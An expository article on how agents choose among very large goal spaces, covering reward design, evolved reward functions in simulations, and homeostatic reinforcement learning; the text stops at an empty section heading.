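# Innate Drives and Learned Goal Selection in Agents with Very Large Goal Spaces

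## What it means to choose among very many goals

Goal selection is how an animal, a person or a machine comes to pursue one outcome out of all those it could consider. Psychologists study it as part of motivation, and artificial intelligence researchers study it because they want machines that keep behaving sensibly when nobody is there to give orders. The process usually goes unnoticed because an employer, a timetable, an empty stomach or a user's request determines the goal.

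Addison (2024), in *la VIDA*, imagines a case where all of these disappear. A robot butler named Alfred loses its family during a sea voyage and ends up on an unfamiliar shore. Its battery is full and every part works, but there is no floor to vacuum and no laundry to put away. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, ran a similar case in simulation. They connected thirteen AI agents, each built on a coding assistant, to simulated bodies and left each one alone on an island for thirty hours with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, but no task. One agent spent most of an hour spelling its name in cubes. Another never went onto the raised platforms and spent most of its time laying out shapes on the ground, including a butterfly and a sailboat. All thirteen started from the same state. A file in each agent's workspace described the agent as curious and easily bored,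 so the agents had some guidance even without a task.

Explaining why such an agent does one thing rather than another requires identifying something in the agent or its history that favours the sailboat over the thousands of other things twelve cubes could form.

### The basic terms

A goal is an outcome, or set of outcomes, that an agent represents and acts to bring about, such as a weeded flower bed for someone who is weeding. A river "seeking" the sea has no goal because it doesn't represent an outcome, and an idle wish isn't a goal because the agent doesn't act on it. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a test that psychologists use to tell goals from habits. An experimenter teaches a rat where to find water in a maze and then moves the water. If the rat stops visiting the old spot after very little retraining, psychologists take that as evidence that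 it was after the water, not merely repeating a route. The outcome need not be possible. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* gives the example of someone who thinks of going to see Rembrandt's *Night Watch* tomorrow, unaware that the museum will be closed.

An agent's goal space is the set of all goals it can represent. For a home cook planning dinner, it includes every meal she could picture, even those she would never make. A selection criterion is whatever ranks or weights candidate goals so that the agent pursues one of them. "Do whatever is due soonest" is a selection criterion for a to-do list, but a criterion doesn't have to be a rule anyone could state.

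Two more terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error from a numerical signal. The reward function is the rule that turns an agent's situation into the signal its learning uses. A chore chart that pays one star per made bed is a reward function (the rule on the chart, that is, and not the stars). The value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a state or plan. A regular customer cheers up at the sight of the bakery's lit window, before eating anything, because earlier visits have taught her what usually comes next. In the standard form, which Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the agent tries to maximise a sum of future rewards in which each step of delay shrinks a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$:

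$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that lies three steps off counts for 7.29 now. The value function estimates this sum.

Abel and Ho stress that utilities matter only for how they rank possible ways of behaving; doubling every utility and adding five changes no choice. Abel, Ho and five colleagues proved in 2021 that some goals cannot be expressed by an ordinary reward function, which looks only at the latest step. For example, a commuter may want to walk home by a different road from the one she took that morning, with no preference about whether she takes the canal or the high street first. If each leg of the trip earns its own reward, the two varied days together earn exactly as much as the two same-road days, because both sums contain the same four rewards. The varied days therefore cannot both score higher than both same-road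 days. To express her goal, the reward for the evening walk would have to depend on which road she took that morning. A goal is therefore different from a reward function, although engineers often use a reward function in place of a goal and this usually works.

An innate drive, such as thirst, is a source of motivation that exists before learning. In animals, innate drives come from evolution. A value prior is a bias, present before the agent has any experience, about which outcomes are worth pursuing, such as a newborn's preference for sweet over bitter. Thirst comes with a value prior, since it favours outcomes that include water. A prior can also exist without a drive, in which case it only biases the agent's choice among the options available.

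### Final and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it leads to something else. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) uses hunger as an example: one way to stop being hungry is to cook, which requires ingredients, but the order in which the cook gets them doesn't matter. A rough test for an instrumental goal is whether the agent drops it once the final goal is met another way. If a neighbour brings over a hot dinner, the cook drops the shopping trip without regret.

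Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) point out in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that reinforcement learning modellers often treat highly rewarding states as end goals and states with high expected reward as subgoals, so that final goals correspond to the reward function and instrumental goals to the value function. Muraven (2017), in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, describes human goals as a hierarchy with a small number at the top, probably ingrained and fixed, that are ultimately responsible for all the goals below them. The hierarchy alone doesn't quite justify the small number, since a hierarchy can have any number of goals at the top. Muraven's better support is that several attempts to catalogue human motives, using different methods, arrived at much the same few clusters.

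People mix final and instrumental goals. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) mentions the amateur painter who paints for pleasure and also wants a beautiful picture. The distinction is still worth keeping because the two kinds of goal need different explanations. An agent can calculate its instrumental goals from a final goal and a model of the world, which may be hard but is a familiar sort of problem. Final goals do not seem to come from that calculation, since on the usual argument a model that only predicts what will happen does not rank the outcomes.

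### Coming up with goals and ranking them

An agent needs goals before it can rank them. Aha (2018) treats these as separate steps in *Goal Reasoning*, a review of research on programs that choose their own objectives. The "formulate" step creates a goal with its constraints and prerequisites. The "select" step picks which of the waiting goals to pursue, after checking that the prerequisites hold and that the agent has the resources. *A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems* (2011) describes a problem that comes before both steps, encoding the drives from which the system generates particular goals to suit the moment.

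The most direct evidence that people generate options separately from ranking them comes from research on actions rather than goals. Smaldino and Richerson (2012) complained in *The Origins of Options* that most decision research skips the generating step because researchers supply the options. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues had people come up with their own. They asked 202 online participants to imagine an evening after dental surgery, with doctor's orders to avoid seeds, moist food and anything that needs much chewing, and to choose a dinner within thirty seconds. Participants then listed every dish that had crossed their minds and rated each one for how much they liked it in general and how well it suited that evening. Of these dishes, 66% scored above the midpoint on general liking and 13% below, compared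 with 49% and 33% on suitability. General preferences had shaped the list even though they were nearly useless for choosing that dinner. After nine such experiments with 3,972 people, the researchers concluded that people use stored values to generate a few candidates, then choose among them by thinking afresh about the situation. The lists depend on participants' memory of what they had thought of, so they surely omit some candidates.

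A simulation in the same work shows why this arrangement might help. The agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action properly takes 1 unit and performing one takes 25. If the agent evaluates every action, it has time to perform only the best one. If it relies on stored values alone, it performs 41 actions of doubtful quality. If it evaluates a shortlist of five before each action, each round takes 30 units, so it performs 34 reasonably well-chosen actions. Whenever stored values matched current ones imperfectly, the best shortlist held between 2 and 12 actions.

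Applying this to goals takes some care, because the simulated agent instantly looks up a stored value for each of its 1,000 options, whereas an agent has no stored value for a kind of goal it has never tried. Part of the selection also happens when candidate goals are generated, because an agent cannot rank a goal it never thinks of. For example, the island agent that laid out a sailboat may not have compared it with a tower.

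### How large the goal space gets

Suppose an agent describes its world with ten yes/no features, such as whether a door is open or a lamp is on. That gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible states. Colas and colleagues treat a goal as a set of constraints on states, so each goal picks out the set of states that satisfy it. Each of the 1,024 states can be in or out of that set, so there are $2^{1024}$, or about $10^{308}$, possible sets to aim for, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. One of these sets is empty, so the agent can never reach it, and another contains every state, so the agent has already reached it. Most of the rest are arbitrary lists of states that no short sentence could summarize.

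The goals people hold are simpler. They fix some features and ignore the others. The goal of satisfying hunger, for example, largely leaves open which food to eat, how and where. Each feature in such a goal has three settings (must be yes, must be no, does not matter), so $n$ features give $3^n$ goals. Ten features give 59,049 goals, which a computer can easily evaluate. Twenty give 3,486,784,401. An agent that evaluated one of these every second would need about 110 years, and each further feature would triple the time. Faster hardware that evaluated a billion goals a second would get through twenty features in about three and a half seconds, but forty would still take about 385 years.

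Even toy worlds can have this many goals. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), a study of how a language-model agent can pick goals to practise, a goal consists of a verb, "grasp" or "grow", and five slots. Any of 25 things can fill each slot: six objects, six plants, six herbivores, six carnivores, or water. That makes $2 \times 25^5 = 19{,}531{,}250$ goals, the vast majority of them impossible. Trying one goal a second would take 226 days, and the experimenters drew smaller samples for training and testing. Even checking which goals are within reach can be impractical. The agent in *Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals* (2023) avoids that check by sampling a few goals for their novelty and pursuing the closest.

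One second per goal is also an optimistic estimate. To evaluate a goal, an agent has to work out how to reach it, how much effort that would take, and what the consequences would be, and the answers become outdated when circumstances change. The agent also can't safely build a plan for a combined goal from plans for its parts. Abel and Ho illustrate this with a rat that bends its path one way to get a big cheese and a small blue one, and the other way to get the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two paths would take the rat straight to the big cheese and past both small ones, so it needs a new plan to collect all three.

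The number of goals can make choosing look harder than it is, because an agent whose criterion has a convenient structure does not have to consider every goal. If a goal's worth is the sum of weights, one for each feature it fixes, then twenty quick checks of the weights are enough to find the best of 3.5 billion goals. Thirst works a little like this, since it makes water matter a great deal and most other things hardly at all. But the weights then determine the choice, and where they came from still needs explaining. Even with unlimited time to go through the list, an agent without a criterion would have no basis for choosing.

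### Where a criterion could come from

Most methods for building goal-directed machines start after a goal has been chosen. In classical planning, as Aha defines it, the program receives a starting state, a goal state and a model of the available actions, and returns a sequence of actions that leads from start to goal. It cannot change the goal. An engineer could add a table that assigns a goal to every situation, but then the engineer would have made the choices and the program would only look them up. In reinforcement learning, an engineer usually makes the same decision by writing the reward function. Molinaro and Collins observe that in most psychological studies of learning, too, the experimenter sets the objective and ignores whatever goals the participants brought with them. This gap matters in practice for machines such as the unmanned underwater vehicles that Aha's group works on,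 which can be out of contact with their operators for weeks.

Molinaro and Collins propose that an agent choose goals as it chooses among other options, by picking the one with the highest value. Amir and colleagues object that this is circular, because an agent's goals determine what it values. Appealing to a higher criterion, such as a balance between usefulness and mental effort, leads to an infinite regress, because the agent's reason for having that criterion must be explained too. Molinaro and Collins accept that their proposal is circular, but suspect that the circularity is real and may help to explain habits and addiction. Amir and colleagues try to avoid it by looking for properties that would be useful whatever the goal. They suggest that an agent should favour goals that sort its possible experiences into classes it can move between with small changes in behaviour. This filter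 seems sensible, and it explains why a chess player in the opening aims to control the centre before aiming for checkmate. However, a great many goals would still pass the filter, and it was supplied by the theorists rather than by the agent.

The regress stops if the agent has a criterion it did not have to choose. Evolution or an engineer may have built it in, or the agent may have learned it from experience, as when people return to tasks at which they have succeeded. The agent may also have absorbed it from other agents. Psychologists call it "goal contagion" when people take up goals they see others pursue, as a doctor's child may settle on medicine. On the island, all three sources could have contributed at once, through the file that described the agents as curious, the notes they carried from hour to hour, and a language model trained on human writing.

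An agent that learns from success must already have a signal that marks some results as successes, and an agent that copies others must already have a reason to copy one individual rather than another. In animals, evolution is the obvious candidate for supplying both.

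## How evolution can set a learner's rewards

Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, but no animal receives a count of its future descendants. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the environment supplies a reward signal, but nature supplies none. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call this the "reward paradox". An engineer training a self-driving car can award points for a quick arrival and deduct them for traffic offences, and a video game comes with a score. An animal in a forest receives only sensations. It senses an apple's sweetness just as it senses the apple's colour, and has to work out for itself that sweetness is good.

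A common answer is that evolution built mechanisms that automatically turn certain sensations into reward. Juechems and Summerfield have no doubt that such mechanisms exist for basic needs like hunger and fatigue. But this leaves open which sensations evolution should make rewarding. In simulations, rewarding only what directly raises fitness, meaning success at surviving and reproducing, is a poor choice for an animal that has to learn within one lifetime.

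### The best reward for a given learner

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) frames the question as an optimisation problem. The agent $A$ is a particular learning program with all its limitations, and it can learn from any reward function $r_A$ in a set $R_A$. It lives in one environment $E$, drawn at random from a range of environments with probabilities $P$. The history $h$ records what the agent observed and did over its life. A fitness function $F$ scores this history, for example by counting the meals the agent ate. The agent has no access to $F$ and learns only from $r_A$.

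The optimal reward function is the one that produces the highest fitness on average. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer treatment of the same framework, write it like this:

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in R_A}\ \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\ \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\,E\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

Read from right to left, the formula takes the fitness of one life, averages it over the lives the agent might lead in one environment, averages again over environments, and selects the reward function with the highest result. On a computer, this means giving the agent a candidate reward function, letting it live in many randomly drawn environments, recording its average fitness, and repeating the process for the next candidate.

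The set $R_A$ has to include the fitness-based reward, which rewards the learner exactly when fitness rises. So by definition, the optimal reward can never do worse than the fitness-based one. Whether it does better depends as much on the learner as on the world. For example, a parent who wants a child to have healthy teeth at forty praises the child for brushing tonight, because praise at forty would come too late to teach anything, but a child who fully understood tooth decay wouldn't need the praise.

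### A reward for drinking

The "Hungry-Thirsty" experiment of Singh and colleagues takes place on a 6×6 grid divided by barriers into four rooms connected by gaps. One corner always has food and another has water. Their locations vary between environments but stay fixed for the agent's whole life of 75,000 steps. Eating stops hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one to fitness. Drinking doesn't itself add to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each step, so a drink lasts about ten steps on average.

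The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward that follows from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step it moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards what it has just seen:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\,]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next situation, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a value between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. This was the best one:

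| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Nearly all of the agent's life falls in the top row, where thirst costs it an extra 0.04 per step. This penalty is what made the difference. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, and fitness peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04. Some other reward functions kept agents thirsty far less often, but those agents valued water so highly that they didn't eat enough. (The 1.0 in the bottom row looks odd, since it pays more for a meal that leaves the agent thirsty. Singh and colleagues disregard the bottom row when they calculate the penalty, because those states are so rare.)

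A fitness-based reward does worse because it is the same whether a hungry agent is thirsty or not. An agent that crosses the grid and drinks gets no extra reward until it has walked to the food and eaten. This makes the value of drinking slow to learn, because Q-learning raises its estimate for an action only after the estimate for the next situation has risen. The value of a meal therefore spreads back along the route to the water one step at a time. With the thirst penalty, drinking improves the agent's reward immediately.

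The simplest fitness-based reward, which is positive for eating and zero otherwise, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect this has to do with exploration. The agent's estimates all start near zero. If every hungry step brings a small negative reward, the actions it has tried soon look worse than the ones it hasn't, so it keeps trying new ones. A reward of zero for hunger doesn't have this effect.

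Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution can build what stays the same across environments into the reward function, while each agent learns what varies. In every environment, agents need water before they can eat, and the best reward function reflects this. The water's location differs between environments, so each agent learns it during its life and stores it in its value function. The design forced part of this result, because the reward functions could depend only on hunger and thirst and so couldn't have favoured a location. But the result would probably hold even if they could depend on location, because an inborn liking for the north-east corner would lead agents to water in only a quarter of environments.

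### Practising on empty boxes

The second experiment produced a reward for something that looks more like play than like a bodily need such as thirst. The grid holds two boxes in randomly chosen corners. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half-open for one step, during which the agent can eat, and then the food escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. Fitness is the number of meals. The researchers tried about 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on hunger and on the state of both boxes.

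In one version, the boxes held food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, agents lived for 20,000 steps and all boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so no behaviour could raise fitness during that time. The best reward function for the second version gave 0.5 for having just eaten with both boxes open and 0.3 with one open. A hungry agent received −0.05 per step, or −0.01 if a box was half-open, so opening a box briefly reduced the penalty even if the box was empty.

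Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. When food appeared at step 10,000, they already knew where the boxes were and how to get to them, and their fitness rose at a nearly constant rate from then on. Agents with the best fitness-based reward only then began to learn that opening boxes leads to food. They also settled on a worse routine, waiting by one box until it closed. The agents that had started with empty boxes ran back and forth between the two, a trip that usually takes less time than waiting for a box to close. As with thirst, more was not always better, since agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

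The reward for opening boxes is as primary as the reward for eating, in the sense that it lasts as long and is built in, rather than acquired by associating boxes with food. This distinguishes it from "shaping rewards", the temporary hints that engineers use to speed up learning and choose so that they leave the best behaviour unchanged. Singh and colleagues point out that adding a shaping reward is equivalent to starting the agent with different estimates, which experience gradually overwrites. A hint that wore off before step 10,000 would be useless here.

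Studies of animals support the same conclusion. Under some conditions, hungry rats will explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. A learned association between exploring and food is unlikely to explain this behavior, because children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little opportunity to learn the connection. Learned rewards also fade unless the thing they predict keeps turning up, and the appeal of exploring does not fade in this way. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution made exploration and play rewarding in themselves, and that these rewards differ from the reward for food only in degree. Eating and play both predict reproductive success, but eating is more closely tied to it.

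### Making up for a learner's faults

A fitness-based reward would lead to the best behaviour if the learner had unlimited time, a stable world and an algorithm that is sure to converge. In a third experiment by Singh and colleagues, though, extra time wouldn't obviously help, because the learner has a false picture of its world.

The agent is a bird on a 3×3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird plans using counts of what has followed each action on each square. It wrongly assumes that its current observation tells it everything relevant, when where the worm can be also depends on where the bird has recently looked. Its planning leads it to expect worms where it has found them before, and it gets stuck.

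The researchers searched over combinations of two rewards, one for eating and one for doing something the bird had not done lately. The best combination was

$$r = 0.147\,\phi_F + 0.989\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where $\phi_F$ is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took this action on this square. Repeating a move after two steps earns about 0.49, and repeating it after fifty earns about 0.97. A meal adds only 0.147. Yet over 10,000 steps, birds with this reward ate 408.7 worms on average, while birds with a reward for eating alone ate 1.1. Birds that moved at random ate 60.5, so the fitness-based reward was much worse than no guidance at all.

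Singh and colleagues relate this to an argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. An agent that fully understood the causes and probabilities in its world would do best if its only aim were to maximise its number of descendants. An agent without that understanding does better if it also cares about intermediate things like food and sex. On this view, an innate drive makes up for what the animal can't work out for itself, or can't work out in time.

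The experiments show that good reward functions of this kind exist, but not that natural selection would find them. The worlds have at most 36 squares. The researchers decided which features a reward could depend on, and in the bird's case they included recency because they expected it to help. They picked the candidate values for the boxes after some trial and error, then searched the candidates more or less exhaustively. The results also don't justify engineers writing such rewards by hand. Textbooks usually advise rewarding what the agent should achieve, not how, because agents often learn to collect the reward for a subgoal and never reach the real goal. Singh and colleagues still think this is good advice for a designer who relies on intuition. Their own reward functions were selected from thousands of candidates, and a slightly different thirst penalty would have been much worse.

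### Letting the evaluation evolve

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) wanted to know whether learning could happen with natural selection as the only feedback. They built a simulation in which, as in nature, nobody lists candidate reward functions and scores them.

Their agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each agent has two small neural networks, which are programs that turn inputs into outputs through adjustable connection weights. The action network chooses where to move. It starts from inherited weights, and these change as the agent learns. The evaluation network looks at the agent's situation and outputs a single number for how good it is. Its weights are also inherited, but they stay fixed for life. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary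 Reinforcement Learning*, who rebuilt this world, write the learning signal as the change in evaluation from one step to the next:

$$r_t = E_t - E_{t-1}$$

If a step towards a plant raises the evaluation from 0.4 to 0.6, the agent becomes more likely to take that step in similar situations. No designer sets the evaluation network to favour plants. An agent could equally inherit a network that rates standing beside a carnivore highly. It would then learn to stand beside carnivores and would probably leave few offspring. Over generations, the evaluation networks that remain should be the ones that lead agents to learn useful behaviour. This differs slightly from the arrangement of Singh and colleagues, because the agents inherit something closer to a ready-made value function than to a reward function.

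Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together were better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. They also ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit to test its long-term stability. But they gave no statistical tests and left out many settings, which made the work hard to repeat. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials for each type of agent, with a limit of 2,000 steps per trial, and measured how long it took for all the agents in a trial to die:

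| Type of agent | Mean survival (steps) |
|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075.5 |
| Learning only | 1,014.6 |
| Fixed weights | 905.4 |
| Random walk | 863.8 |
| Evolution only | 836.9 |

Agents that combined evolution and learning again lasted longest, but not by much. Agents that only learned lasted 151 steps longer than random walkers, and adding evolution gained only another 61. Natural selection had not shaped what the learning-only agents learned from, so evolved values can account for only a modest part of the improvement. Evolution alone did worse than random walking, though 2,000 steps may be too short for selection to achieve much. The form of the agent mattered more than either evolution or learning: when Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of soft if-then rules, agents that combined evolution and learning lasted 1,277.1 steps, and those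 that only learned lasted 1,149.1.

Another reason for caution about the original design is that its evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these directly affect survival and reproduction. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, thought this made the task too easy, and tested whether a useful evaluation could evolve from inputs that are much harder to interpret. They also had a theoretical reason for studying inherited evaluation. An animal needs a way to judge whether a learned change in behaviour is an improvement. If it had to learn that judgement too, it would face the same regress as an agent that chooses its own selection criterion. At least one "motivation system", as they call it, therefore can't be learned.

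The experiments used three abstract worlds, each with sixteen states and four actions. One rule determined which state followed each action, and another gave each state a fitness of −1, 0 or 1. The agent saw only a four-digit binary code for its current state and never learned the fitness of any state. Populations of 60 agents evolved for at least 200 generations, some with learning and some without.

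Inherited values plus learning is not always a better design than inherited behaviour, since learning reliably helped in only one of the three worlds. In that world, agents of the simplest design reached an average fitness of 0.441 after 200 generations without learning, and 0.632 when each agent had 500 rounds of practice. In another world the figures were 0.685 without learning and 0.627 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Batali and Grundy attribute the pattern to how well each problem splits into two parts. In the world where learning helped, the rules for fitness and movement are both fairly simple, but it is hard to combine them to work out the best action. Evolution could supply a rough sense of which states are good, and each agent could learn how to reach them. In the other two worlds the separate parts were hard compared with the whole, so splitting the problem gained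 little.

The evolved evaluations were also inaccurate, often in useful ways. One agent's evaluation network rated state 14 almost as high as possible, though its real fitness is 0. From state 12, the agent can't reach any state with a fitness of 1, and two of its four actions lead to a state with a fitness of −1. Because it overvalued state 14, it learned to go there and avoid the harm. An observer who used this network to infer what is good for the agent would be wrong, even though the network helped the agent. The bird's rewards would be misleading in the same way, since its reward for novelty far outweighs its reward for food.

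### When learned behaviour becomes innate

Batali and Grundy's agents needed less learning as the generations passed. In one population, agents of generation 400 behaved better at the start of life than agents of generation 20 did after 100 rounds of practice. This is a version of the Baldwin effect, named after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed in 1896 that learning can steer evolution even though offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. Learning takes time and mistakes reduce fitness, so agents that happen to start closer to the right behaviour have an advantage. Each world also followed the same rules in every generation, which helped the right behaviour become innate. In the Hungry-Thirsty grid, the route to the water could not have become innate, because it differed for each agent.

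Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, obtained a different result with a method they call evolutionary conditioning. They trained each neural network briefly and then scored it. They made the next generation by adding small random changes to the weights that the best networks had before training. Offspring therefore inherited nothing their parents had learned, so selection favoured networks that were good at learning the task.

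One task was to learn which attributes belong to which items, for example that a canary can fly and sing. An ordinary network needed 1,597 passes through the material to reach the required accuracy, while a network that had been through 4,000 generations of conditioning needed 148. Before this training, though, the conditioned networks did no better at the task than they had before conditioning. The same was true of balancing a pole on a moving platform. After 2,000 generations of conditioning, a network without further training kept the pole up for 5.28 steps, about the same as an untrained network's 6.88. Networks trained in ordinary ways kept it up for the full 1,000 steps.

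The timing of the scoring probably explains why behaviour became innate in one study and not in the other. Batali and Grundy counted every action from the start of life, so early mistakes lowered slow learners' scores. Midler and Pan Vazquez scored networks only after training, so a clumsy start didn't affect the score. Real animals fall in between, depending on how long their parents protect them. A foal that can't stand soon after birth is in danger, while a human baby can spend a year learning to walk.

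Evolutionary conditioning is weaker evidence about rewards than the other simulations, because the researchers supplied the training signal and evolution set only the starting point for learning. The networks also faced the same task in every generation, so the experiment doesn't show that conditioning would help them learn something new. It does suggest that evolution can prepare an animal to learn without giving it any visible skill at birth, which makes innate contributions easy to overlook.

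### How much evolution could build in

In all these simulations, evolution, or the search that stands in for it, has to attach values to a fairly small number of conditions, such as being thirsty or standing near a half-open box. Juechems and Summerfield doubt that human values fit this pattern. A hamburger is worth more to a hungry person, and a built-in reward can allow for this if it depends on the state of the body. Singh and colleagues do this by treating the animal's body as part of the learning system's environment. But the same hamburger is worth less to someone who is nervous about an exam, and may be worth nothing to a committed vegetarian. Juechems and Summerfield find it much harder to count moods and moral convictions as part of the environment. They suggest that people learn new target states, for things like financial security, and work towards them much as the body works to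 keep its temperature steady.

This objection limits what evolved rewards can explain on their own, but it doesn't count against evolved rewards for water or exploration. The vegetarian's ancestors didn't evolve a distaste for hamburgers, so hers must come from something she learned. The innate part can only be whatever made her care about the reasons she was given.

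## Bodily needs and the choice between them

Researchers can most precisely describe the evolved rewards that keep the body alive, because they can measure what those rewards protect. A mammal dies if its temperature, body water or blood sugar strays too far outside a narrow range. The body works to keep each of these variables at a level called its setpoint, a process known as homeostasis.

A few setpoints can shrink a huge goal space. If a mouse in a garden shed cares only about food, water and temperature, nearly all the billions of ways it could arrange the straw and flowerpots are worth nothing to it. It is left with a few goals, such as eating, drinking and getting warm. The mouse still has to weigh them against each other, because it can't eat and drink at the same time.

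### Drive as distance from a setpoint

The psychologist Clark Hull proposed in 1943 that animals act to reduce their drives, which grow as the body moves away from a setpoint. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) describes drive as a measure of the animal's discomfort. Hull's theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but some common behaviour didn't fit it. Animals often eat and drink before they have any deficit. People work for money, which doesn't itself relieve hunger. Animals also don't find food rewarding when it goes straight into a vein, even though it corrects a deficit as well as a meal does.

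Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, reformulated Hull's idea using reinforcement learning. Older models of homeostasis could produce a command like "go and eat", but they didn't explain how an animal learns where the food is. Reinforcement learning explains this but takes the reward as given. In the combined theory, the state of the body determines the reward, and an ordinary learning algorithm learns which actions lead to it.

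The internal state is a list of numbers $H = (h_1, \dots, h_N)$, one for each variable the body regulates, and the setpoint $H^*$ is the list of their ideal values. Drive is the distance between the two:

$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}$$

With $m = n = 2$, this is ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. If an outcome changes the internal state by $K$, its primary reward is the resulting fall in drive:

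$$r = D(H) - D(H + K)$$

Suppose an animal is short of 1 unit of food and 3 units of water. Its drive is $\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2} = 3.162$. One unit of water reduces the drive to $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} = 2.236$, so the reward is 0.93. The table compares this with other cases.

| Food deficit | Water deficit | Animal takes | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 unit of water | 3.162 | 2.236 | 0.93 |
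| 1 | 3 | 1 unit of food | 3.162 | 3.000 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 unit of water | 1.414 | 1.000 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 unit of water | 1.000 | 1.414 | −0.41 |

The same drink gives a reward of 0.93, 0.41 or −0.41 depending on the body's state. The last is negative because the animal has drunk past its setpoint. The food would have given a reward of 1.00 if the animal had not been thirsty, so strong thirst makes food much less rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin cite similar effects in real animals. For example, a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

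With straight-line distance, an animal that lacks only water gets a reward of 1 for a unit of water, whether the deficit is 10 or 1. But rats work harder for food the longer they have gone without it, so Keramati and Gutkin choose exponents with $n > m > 1$. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the drive from a single need is the square of its deficit, so a unit of water gives a reward of 19 at a deficit of 10 but only 1 at a deficit of 1.

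### Why seeking reward keeps the body stable

An animal that chases this reward will also keep its body as close to the setpoint as it can, provided that it discounts the future. Write $D_0$ for the drive at the start and $D_1, D_2, \dots$ for the drive after each step. The discounted sum of rewards is

$$(D_0 - D_1) + \gamma(D_1 - D_2) + \gamma^2(D_2 - D_3) + \dots$$

Every drive after $D_0$ appears twice. The sum subtracts it at one step and adds it back at the next, slightly discounted. If the path ends at the setpoint, where drive is zero, collecting the terms gives

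$$D_0 - (1-\gamma)\,(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots)$$

The animal can't change $D_0$, and $1-\gamma$ is positive, so it can increase the total reward only by reducing the discounted sum of drives in the brackets.

If the animal in the table takes three units of water and then one of food to reach its setpoint, its discounted drives add up to 4.32 and its discounted rewards to 2.73, with $\gamma = 0.9$. If it eats first and then drinks, the drives add up to 5.61 and the rewards to 2.60. Without discounting, both orders earn 3.16, and so would a route on which the animal nearly died of thirst, because every rise in drive cancels against a later fall.

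Keramati and Gutkin take this as a reason why animals discount the future, but they have shown only that discounting is necessary if the brain rewards *changes* in drive. If each step were instead penalized by the animal's current drive, an animal with a finite life could add up the penalties without discounting and still prefer the safer path.

Laurencon and colleagues object that the body in the 2014 model changes only when the agent acts, so the agent could reach its setpoint once and then stop for good. Real bodies constantly lose water and burn sugar. The researchers rebuilt the theory in continuous time with a body that drifts unless the agent acts, and the equivalence between reward and stability still held.

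An animal also has to learn which internal states are dangerous without dying in one of them. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent with a single internal variable that started 30 units from its setpoint and moved one unit up or down per trial. The agent moved at random at first, so the chance of ten wrong steps in a row was 1 in 1,024, and each wrong step was punished, which made the agent less likely to repeat it. Over a million trials, the agent never strayed more than 40 units from the setpoint. Among 100,000 agents that ran for 1,500 trials each, the furthest any strayed was 61 units. The agents could learn in time because their state worsened gradually. One mouthful of a poisonous berry can be fatal, so an animal would need some built-in aversion or a cautious parent to protect it from poison.

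### Acting before the need arises

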